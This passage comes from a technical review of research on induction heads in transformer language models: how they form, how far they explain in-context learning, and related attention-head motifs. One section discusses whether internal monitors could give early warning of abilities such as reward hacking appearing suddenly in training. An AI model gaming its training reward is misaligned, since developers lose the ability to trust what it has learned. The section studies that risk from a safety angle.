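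Studies also disagree about timing because they measure different events. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) recorded when the induction circuit reached its final size, rather than when it began to form. In models with about a billion active parameters, this happened at around 6 billion tokens when the training text was the Pile, and at 20 to 23 billion when it was DCLM. According to the paper, "phase transition" has become ambiguous, because heads that attend mainly to the first token became common much later. In the two DCLM models, that change reached its halfway point at 264 and 419 billion tokens.

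Induction heads form only if copying from earlier text helps predict the next token. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text and varied how often a token repeated an earlier one (frequency) and how often a repeated token had the same successor as before (reliability). Both had to be high enough, but reliability mattered more. The heads formed when 10% of tokens were repeats and half of those had the same successor, but not when half of the tokens were repeats and only 10% of those had the same successor, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. According to the fitted formula, for the best head to reach an induction score of 0.5, reliability has to be about 37% if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% if only 1% are.

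Induction heads can form without anything special appearing in the text just beforehand. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to the heads, and found these samples throughout training rather than concentrated around the jump. The heads kept developing even when the researchers hid 95% of the samples in the critical period.

Forming the heads early brings only a temporary advantage. *What Survives the Reset* describes models that were first trained briefly on natural language. After 10 million words of the main training, their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 45% lower than that of models trained from scratch, mostly because they already had an induction circuit. After 300 million words the gap was 1%, because the other models had learned to do the same thing.

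### Why the change is sudden

If useful text arrives steadily, the jump must come from how the model learns the circuit. An induction circuit helps only when several parts work together, and each part gets little training signal while the others are missing.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which a model learns several quantities but is judged only on their product. In the simplest version there are three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should be 1:

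loss = ½ (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent changes a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. So the loss barely moves for a long time and then drops quickly once the numbers have grown.

To test whether induction circuits behave this way, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only models on a matching task. Each sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture showing one of the two characters again. The model had to output that character's label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them did not help. For a long time the models chose between the two labels at random, and then their accuracy rose abruptly from 50% to nearly 100%.

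The researchers repeated the training while supplying the correct output of one part of the circuit from the start, a technique they call clamping. This let them watch the other parts learn on their own. They identified three parts that depend on one another:

| Part of the circuit | What it does | What made it slower to learn |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Attends to the preceding token and copies it forward | Not tested separately |
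| Matching | Compares the query with the keys | More kinds of character |
| Copying | Moves the label to the output | More possible labels |

When the researchers supplied no part of the circuit, the sudden change took about 200,000 training iterations. When they supplied the first layer, it took about 75,000. When they supplied matching as well, copying improved smoothly, without a jump. Learning to copy could therefore delay the whole circuit, although earlier accounts had mostly treated it as the easy part.

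Singh and colleagues don't claim that the parts form in a fixed order. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, found an order in a similar task with 32 possible labels, eight of which appeared in each text. The network first learned to guess one of those eight, which raised its accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. In Reddy's simplified model, this guessing stage gradually trains the final classifier to recognise the labels, and the two attention layers then learn very quickly because their stacked softmaxes create a steep drop in the loss.

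The easy first step of guessing among the labels in the text seems to help the model learn the task. When Reddy used the same eight labels in every text, this guessing no longer brought any gain, and the model learned the task properly in only two of six training runs.

### Counting tokens before counting pairs

An easy strategy can also get in the way. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to work out the probabilities from the sequence itself. Consider a short sequence with three possible states:

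1 1 0 1 2 1 1 1 0 1 2 0 1 1 2

The models went through three strategies, which give different predictions for the next state:

| Strategy | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all states as equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Count how often each state has occurred | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Count what followed earlier 2s | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The third strategy needs an induction head, which Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head because it estimates probabilities from all the earlier matches instead of copying a single token. The models used the second strategy for a long time before switching abruptly to the third.

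To test whether counting states is a useful step towards forming induction heads, Edelman and colleagues first trained models on chains in which all states are equally common in the long run, so counting them is useless. The models formed induction heads directly. They then added sequences for which counting states is the best possible strategy, and the induction heads formed later, even though none of the original data had been removed.

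The simpler strategy helped the circuit form in Reddy's task but delayed it here. A likely reason is that guessing among the labels trains a component that the finished circuit needs, whereas counting states gives a fairly good answer without the circuit.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) identifies two weak regularities in Markov chain data that push a model from the simpler strategy towards an induction head. One is that the next state is slightly more likely than chance to equal the state before the current one, which rewards paying some attention to the preceding position. As the paper's theory predicted, removing this regularity made that attention initially grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

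### Memorising instead of using the prompt

A model can sometimes do well in training without an induction head, by storing the answers in its weights. In Reddy's experiments, models relied more on the prompt when there were many classes of item, when items of the same class varied, and when each text contained several examples of the relevant class. The first two conditions make memorising harder, and the third makes the prompt more useful. Reddy suggests that models learn both solutions at the same time, and that learning slows once either has brought the loss close to zero.

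Natural language has a few very common words and many rare ones. When Reddy gave the classes a similar distribution, the model memorised the common classes and learned to use the prompt for rare ones.

Gibson and colleagues studied the same competition by training models on a fixed set of Markov chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, a model memorised them, using each sequence only to recognise which chain had produced it and then recalling that chain's probabilities. With more chains, it formed an induction head and could also predict sequences from chains it had never seen. Slowing the formation of the induction circuit roughly doubled the number of chains needed for this switch, and speeding up memorisation raised it tenfold, as one would expect if the model settles on whichever solution it learns first.

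Among 64 models close to the threshold that differed only in their random seed, some formed an induction head early and others never did. A developer who repeats a training run with a different seed can therefore get a model that works differently inside and fails on different inputs.

The induction head can also disappear. When the number of chains was between the lower threshold and an estimated upper threshold of about 7,000, models first formed an induction head and later drifted towards memorising. Their training loss kept improving while their predictions for unfamiliar chains got worse. The induction measure fell during this change, which could not have been detected from the training loss alone.

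### Blending contexts of several lengths

Counting pairs gives no probability to a successor that hasn't appeared yet. In the example sequence, only 0 and 1 have followed the state 2, so the third strategy gives another 2 no chance. The problem gets worse when a prediction depends on several preceding tokens, because exact matches for a longer context are rarer. Older language models, which counted short runs of words called n-grams, dealt with this by smoothing, which reserved some probability for unseen continuations and combined counts for long contexts with counts for shorter ones.

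Induction heads can do both, according to D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. Suppose the next token depends on the last two. For each earlier position, the head counts how many of the two preceding tokens agree with the current context, and gives the position a weight of

e^(β × number of agreements)

where β is a learned number. If β is 2, an exact match has a weight of about 55, a half match 7.4 and a mismatch 1. Consider a text with one exact match, followed by X, and ten half matches, all followed by Y. Ignoring mismatches, the head gives X about 42% and Y about 58%. With ten exact matches instead of one, X would get about 88%. The head thus relies on the longer context when it has enough examples and falls back on shorter ones when it doesn't. The classical method known as Jelinek–Mercer smoothing also mixes contexts of different lengths,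 but it fixes the proportions in advance.

The start token can supply the other kind of smoothing, because attending to it adds the same small amount to the count of every possible continuation. Adding one to each count in the example sequence changes the prediction from 50%, 50% and 0% to 40%, 40% and 20%. The new prediction is the best possible estimate if every set of transition probabilities was equally likely beforehand.

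D'Angelo and colleagues confirmed that trained transformers, including ordinary ones with MLPs, develop these attention patterns. Their experiments used only five different tokens and contexts of two, so they don't establish how much smoothing happens in a large language model. The results are still a reason to be cautious with induction scores, because attention to half matches or to the start token lowers a head's score but may improve the model's predictions.

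### Could a monitor see such a change coming?

Olsson and colleagues thought the phase change might matter for safety because harmful abilities could also appear suddenly. Their example was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers intended. A developer would want an internal measurement that gives some warning of such a change.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory suggesting that previous-token heads may form abruptly, without any advance signal, which would limit how well any monitor could predict them. Lavie and colleagues calculated which attention pattern a one-layer model should settle on when trained to copy the preceding token with a given amount of data. With ordinary softmax attention, two patterns compete: attending evenly to all tokens and attending to the preceding token.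 In their experiments, attention jumped from the first pattern to the second at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the right pattern developed gradually.

But their calculation compares models trained on different amounts of data rather than following a single model through training. Studies that did follow training found changes before the jump. Reddy's models first learned to choose among the labels in the text, and in the simplified transformer of Gibson and colleagues, the two decisive parameters grew steadily well before the loss fell. Aoyama and colleagues could estimate the timing from the training settings alone. A developer who already knows which circuit to expect may therefore get some warning before it appears.

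The induction score may give a little advance warning of a change in behaviour. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, the models' accuracy at continuing repeated random text always jumped shortly after the score did. But accuracy only measures whether the model ranks the right token first. That token had already begun to rise in the ranking when the score rose, so a more sensitive test of behaviour might have shown the change just as early.

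Sudden changes can also happen later in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracked heads that fetch information from earlier in a long text. In the model OLMo-2, their number stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449. This was a single training run, but it suggests that a developer would have to keep measuring throughout training.

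These experiments show that an internal measure can track a change in a model's behaviour, in a case where researchers already understood the mechanism and had built the measure around it. None of them involved a harmful behaviour. To monitor reward hacking in the same way, a developer would first have to find a circuit that reward hacking depends on. A rising induction score shows only that a model is getting better at continuing patterns in its prompt, whether the pattern is a list of names or a series of harmful answers.

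## How much of in-context learning do induction heads explain?

Induction heads form in the same short period of training when a model's token-loss difference jumps. Partly for this reason, Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. Later experiments confirm that induction heads matter a great deal for copying and for the token-loss difference, but the evidence now suggests that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on another type of head.

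### The 2022 hypothesis

A head that could only copy exact repeats would be little help in translating a sentence or sorting examples into categories. Olsson and colleagues suggested that in large models the same heads also complete looser patterns:

[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]

Here A* resembles A, and B* resembles B. They found a head that does this in a model with 13 billion parameters. They gave the model short lines that each followed one of four templates and were labelled with the template's number. For example, "April fish" and "January bird" are both a month followed by an animal, while "grey bird" is a colour followed by an animal. When the model had to label "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", even though "grey bird" shares a word with it. On similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct positions. The head also had a prefix-matching score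 of 0.94 on random text, so it counts as an induction head by the behavioural definition.

Such examples show what induction heads can do, but not how much of in-context learning they account for. To estimate that, Olsson and colleagues removed heads from trained models and measured the change in token-loss difference. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations, but only on models with at most six layers. They ran none on their full-scale models, which had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The number of heads in a model with N parameters is roughly proportional to N^(1/3), and the compute needed to test each head is proportional to N, so testing every head takes compute roughly proportional to N^(4/3). A model 1,000 times larger therefore needs about 10,000 times as much compute.

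In the small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the difference, which reveals a weakness in the measure. If the loss is 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, and removing a head raises these to 4.5 and 3.9, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6 even though the model has become worse at both positions.

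Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The argument that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models rests mostly on extrapolation from small ones. Large models go through the same phase change as small models and form induction heads during it. But Olsson and colleagues noted that other composition-based heads might form in the same period. Large models have more heads available for such mechanisms, which could together contribute more than induction heads do.

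The token-loss difference also doesn't measure most of the advantage that larger models have over smaller ones. They gain most of it within the first ten tokens, well before the 50th, so the difference is similar in small and large models after the phase change.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy after ablating heads in two larger models, Llama 3 8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2 20B (2,304 heads). They took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with average outputs. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

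In some of their tasks, the model had to recognise an abstract pattern. In the repetition task, the prompt labelled strings such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random strings as "Bar", and the model had to label a new string. The labels had no relevant meaning, so the model had to learn the rule from the examples. Other tasks used pairs of words, where a fruit followed by an animal might be "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". When the model had to label "mango shark", none of the examples paired "mango" with an animal, so it had to match categories rather than words.

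The table shows accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Model and task | Intact | Without top 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, centre-embedding (such as G L O L G) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% |

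Removing about ten heads from Llama lowered its performance on the repetition task by 31.6 percentage points, which the paper's headline figure gives as a loss of up to about 32%. Removing 3% of the heads brought its performance on the letter patterns close to guessing.

Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of heads cut this benefit by 64%, while removing random heads cut it by 12%. On judging the sentiment of film reviews, the benefit fell by 113%, so the examples now made the model slightly worse. Hate speech detection showed no such gap between induction heads and random ones.

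To check that the induction pattern itself was responsible, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into zero attention. With this pattern blocked in the top 1% of heads, Llama's accuracy on the repetition task fell to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% it reached with those heads removed. In InternLM2, blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads hurt performance more than removing them.

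These results show that heads with high induction scores matter for some few-shot tasks in fairly large models, but they show less clearly that the heads matter because of induction. The blocked tokens included the labels "Foo" and "Bar", so the experiment would also disable a head that read the labels for another purpose. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledged that their experiments couldn't rule out additional mechanisms.

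### Function vector heads

Function vector heads carry a compact representation of a task, such as "give the opposite of this word", called a function vector. Researchers can extract this vector from a model that has seen examples of the task and add it to the residual stream for a prompt without examples. The model then often performs the task.

Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To find a head's function vector score for a task, they took three steps:

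1. They ran the model on prompts with correct examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", and averaged the head's output.
2. They shuffled the answers, as in "hot: short, tall: cold, big:", so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replacing the head's output with the average from the first step.

The score is the resulting change in the model's output for the right answer:

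score = P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it)

If the replacement raised the probability of "small" from 5% to 12%, the score would be 0.07. A head gets a high score if its output alone restores some of the information that shuffling destroyed. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores over many tasks, using 100 prompts for each.

The top 2% of heads by this score overlapped with the top induction heads by at most 15% in any model, and they were usually in slightly later layers. The two scores were still correlated.

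*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function vector heads into "writers", which promote the demonstrated task, and "cancellers", which work against it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every setting tested, across three Pythia models and two families of rules. Removing a whole group of heads at once can therefore hide that some of them lower accuracy.

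### Removing one type of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt first removed the top 1% to 20% of heads, ranked by either induction score or function vector score. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova's results. As more heads were removed, the two lists overlapped more, so the experiment couldn't separate the two mechanisms.

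They then repeated the experiment without removing heads that scored highly on both measures. When removing induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% by function vector score, and when removing function vector heads, they spared the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still hurt it badly, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. Most of the apparent effect of induction heads had therefore come from those that also had high function vector scores.

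By contrast, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had no more effect than removing random heads. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small models, though they didn't exclude function vector heads and used different models and training data.

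*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with exclusion on three models of about 3 billion parameters, each with a different design. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. The main finding therefore holds beyond the models Yin and Steinhardt chose.

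But the comparison favours function vector heads, because they are chosen for their causal effect on few-shot answers, whereas induction heads are chosen only for where they attend on random text. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others. Even so, their experiment mainly shows that an induction score is a poor guide to a head's importance for few-shot tasks. It doesn't explain how function vector heads identify the task, and some of them may do so partly by matching and copying.

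### Why earlier studies reached a different conclusion

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference, which induction heads strongly affect. Most researchers take "in-context learning" to mean few-shot accuracy, so the claim that induction heads account for most of it sounds much broader to them than a claim about token loss.

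The correlation between the two scores explains why Crosbie and Shutova also saw large effects on few-shot accuracy. They selected heads by induction score alone, so they probably removed some function vector heads as well. Their results don't show how much accuracy would have fallen if they had kept those heads.

Model size also matters. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, the two types of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Researchers who studied only small models could reasonably have concluded that induction heads were at least as important as the other type.

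The tasks differ as well. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the right label always appeared somewhere in the prompt, so a head could supply it by copying. A model that has to give the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China can't copy the answer from the prompt. Induction heads do seem essential for some tasks where the answer appears in the prompt. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the prompt. Removing all the induction heads reduced the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but still better than chance.

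Induction heads may matter for more than copying text. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to read written sentences aloud. They report that removing the top induction heads eliminated this ability. The demonstration sentences in their basic test shared no words with the new sentence, so the model couldn't have succeeded by repeating an earlier recording.

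### Do function vector heads develop from induction heads?

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads and found that many function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. They saw no heads shift in the other direction.

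Yin and Steinhardt considered two explanations. Induction heads may be an early version of function vector heads, which a model replaces once it has learned a better method. This fits the one-way change from induction heads to function vector heads, but it doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall as the other mechanism develops. If so, function vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, but removing them still did a lot of damage. They suggested testing the first explanation by interfering with induction heads during training.

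Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. They trained one in the usual way, and for the other they left out the loss on any token that completed a pair seen earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" appeared twice, for example, the second model was not trained to predict the second "Potter". This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss and most of the reward for copying.

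The method, called HAPAX, greatly weakened induction. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random text correctly 93.7% of the time, and the HAPAX model did so 13.3% of the time. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, reached 93.5%, so the loss of copying didn't come simply from training on fewer tokens. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Six of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads lowered the logit of the correct token.

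The HAPAX model could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that required generating an answer rather than extracting it from the prompt, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some tasks had only a few possible answers, so the right answer sometimes appeared in the prompt's examples by chance. When the researchers excluded those cases, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The HAPAX model also developed function vector heads, which remained important for these tasks.

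The experiment also suggested that the token-loss difference largely measures copying. The measure jumped in the ordinary model but got worse over training in the HAPAX model, even though both could learn tasks from examples. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that the model couldn't predict by copying, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model too.

Strong induction heads therefore don't seem to be a necessary step towards function vector heads. But the HAPAX model still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment can't show that a model could do without them entirely. A stricter version, which also left out tokens that nearly repeated an earlier pair, did worse than the ordinary model when the answers were absent from the examples, averaging 12.8%. That version left out more than half of the tokens, so it may have lost other useful training too. Both models were also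 poor at many of the tasks, and the main results come from a single training run of each.

### Training a model to have more induction heads

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention by adding artificial copying exercises to the training text to see whether stronger induction heads would make models better at few-shot tasks. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens, a separator and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, an exercise preceded about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions reversed the second copy or mixed the two directions. The models had 0.13, 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, and models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

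At the two smaller model sizes, the exercises produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers. Sabry and Belz describe this as a reliable increase in induction activity, but it didn't hold at a billion parameters, where the model trained only on natural text had earlier and higher peaks in its induction scores.

The exercises did not consistently improve performance. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. On few-shot tasks such as changing capital letters or choosing an item from a list, the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone. The exercises also made models worse at predicting ordinary text, although the effect was smaller in larger models. Perplexity rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest.

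Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads. No layer has more than 24 heads, so the top 2% is one head per layer. The table shows the percentage change in the models' average score on these few-shot tasks.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copying exercises: induction heads removed | With copying exercises: random heads removed |
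|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing the top induction heads did the most damage to the models trained only on natural text. The contrast is clearest at the two smaller sizes, where the exercises had increased induction activity but reduced the damage from removing the top heads. At a billion parameters, the natural-text model had stronger induction heads, so its larger loss is less surprising. The figures are noisy, since removing random heads from one model raised its score by 17%.

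If ablating induction heads only slightly reduces performance, the model may not use induction for the task, or it may have spare heads that take over, which is the explanation Sabry and Belz favour. To find out which, a researcher would have to ablate the spare heads too.

### Having induction heads and depending on them

A high induction score shows that a mechanism is present in a model, but not that a particular behaviour depends on it. Among small models, the score may also be a poor predictor of which ones benefit most from context. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured the best induction head in each of eight small models and found scores from 0.87 to 0.98, where a random head would score about 0.01. Models with higher scores tended to gain more from context, but with only eight models the correlation of 0.57 could have arisen by chance (p = 0.14). Removing the top head impaired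 copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia 70M, the measure of copying fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP.

Two models can also have similar induction scores but depend on their induction heads to different degrees. Kapl and colleagues compared a standard transformer with a looped model, which runs the text through the same eight layers twice. The two models' strongest induction heads had similar average scores at the end of training. Yet when the researchers removed a large share of the induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, both few-shot performance and the token-loss difference fell further in the looped model. They trained each design only once, so they couldn't tell how much reliance on induction heads varies between training runs of the same design.

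Even within one model, very similar tasks can depend on induction heads to different degrees. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on sequences in which the third item should repeat the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Then removing seven symbolic induction heads, which continue abstract patterns rather than particular tokens, lowered accuracy to 65% on ABA but left it at 89% on ABB. To find out whether a behaviour depends on a set of heads, an auditor therefore has to remove those heads and test that behaviour, because results from even a closely related task may not carry over.

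## Which other head motifs are known, and do they recur across models?

Attention heads do many jobs besides copying repeated text. Some raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", and others lower the logit of a word that has already appeared. Some induction heads match meanings as well as exact tokens. If these motifs recur across models, an auditor who examines a new model will know which heads to look for.

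### Copying meanings as well as tokens

Olsson and colleagues examined three heads in their model with 13 billion parameters. All three attend to the right places on repeated random text, but they do different things on meaningful text:

| What the head does | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies text literally | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translates between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
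| Labels lines that follow the same pattern | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The pattern-matching head connected "January bird" with "April fish". The translation head attends to the word in the earlier version of the sentence that corresponds to the next word of the translation. It doesn't always raise that word's logit directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output. That would also fit its low copying score, which measures only the direct effect on the logits.

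They suggest two reasons why one head might both copy and translate. Copying may be a special case of a more general rule, as translating English into English is a special case of translation. Alternatively, the head may always match similar vectors, and earlier layers may have given an English word and its French equivalent similar vectors. Three hand-picked heads aren't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right or how common such heads are.

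A head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words, which they call concept induction heads. They tested words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". In each prompt, a string of random tokens came before the word, then the same string appeared again, followed by "w". They took a head's output from just before the second "w" and patched it into a prompt with a different first half. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head's output had carried information about more than the next token. With random tokens in place of a real word, the largest effects were at most a third as big, so these heads seem to copy meaningful units and not just longer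 strings.

Concept heads attend to the last token of a word, where models tend to store its meaning, while ordinary induction heads attend to the token they are about to copy. The two groups overlap little. In Llama 2 7B, removing the ordinary induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left it able to translate words and give synonyms and antonyms. Removing the concept heads impaired those three tasks and left nonsense copying intact. The model could still copy lists of English words when either group was removed.

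With 32 ordinary induction heads removed, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated exactly. Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as a list comprehension. Results were similar in OLMo 2 7B, but removing ordinary induction heads had less clear effects in Pythia 6.9B.

The concept heads' output doesn't seem tied to a particular language. Feucht and colleagues took the output of 80 of these heads on a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched it into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads between translation prompts instead changed the output language but kept the meaning.

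An auditor who measures only induction scores would miss changes in the concept heads, because the random text used to compute those scores contains no meaningful words for these heads to copy.

### Several motifs in one circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the park, John handed the ball to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The circuit works as follows:

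1. At "went", previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John".
2. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to "went". Both write a signal that the name is a repeat, together with the position of the first "John".
3. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this signal.
4. Name-mover heads, also at "to", use the signal in their queries. It steers their attention away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

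An induction head would normally promote "went" after "John", but this circuit uses its output as a pointer to an earlier position. To check this, Wang and colleagues patched in the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads from sentences with a different position signal. The resulting drop in the model's preference for "Mary" was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the inhibition heads directly. Using sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect. An auditor who assumed that every induction head promotes the token it attends to would misread this circuit.

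The circuit has 26 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with an average, the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" was still 87% of its original size. If the circuit were a complete account of the mechanism, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should make both worse by the same amount. But a search for counterexamples found sets of heads for which the results differed by up to 87% of the original gap. This is partly because the model has backup heads, which took over when all three main name-mover heads were removed, so the gap shrank by only 5%.

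If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as this explanation says, it should struggle when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

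GPT-2 small's success rate on this task also depends on how one measures it. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of their ordinary sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which used the task to study the model's mistakes, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The lower figure may reflect a stricter test in which "Mary" must rank above every other word, not just "John".

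### Heads that suppress copying

Two heads in this circuit push against the right answer by lowering the logit of "Mary". *Copy Suppression* explains what one of them does on ordinary text. Take "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. The copy-suppression head attends to the earlier "love", because its query reflects the word that the model is about to predict.
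3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The head therefore often improves predictions, although it looks harmful on the task with Mary and John, where the right answer repeats a name from earlier in the sentence.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept only its attention to words the model was already predicting strongly, and only its lowering of those words' logits. The model's predictions then changed 23.1% as much as when they removed the head's entire direct effect, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of that effect. They measured this on ordinary web text, whereas most circuit studies test a single task. The explanation doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

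Copy suppression also complicates ablation experiments. When researchers remove the name-mover heads, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly. The suppressing heads then lower the logit for "Mary" by less, which partly makes up for the loss. In this task, the two suppressing heads account for 39% of the compensation. The researchers also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium, and a weaker form of it in Pythia.

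### Heads that find the next item in a sequence

When a successor head attends to an item in an ordered sequence, such as "January", it raises the logit of the next item, "February". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified these heads from the models' weights. To test a head on "Monday", for example, they ran the token through the embedding and the first MLP, applied the head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. The head passed if "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day. To count as a successor head, it had to pass for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, including numbers, months and letters. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

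One head can handle all these sequences because the model represents an item's place separately from the type of sequence. The vector for "February" is approximately

vector("February") ≈ vector(second place) + vector(month)

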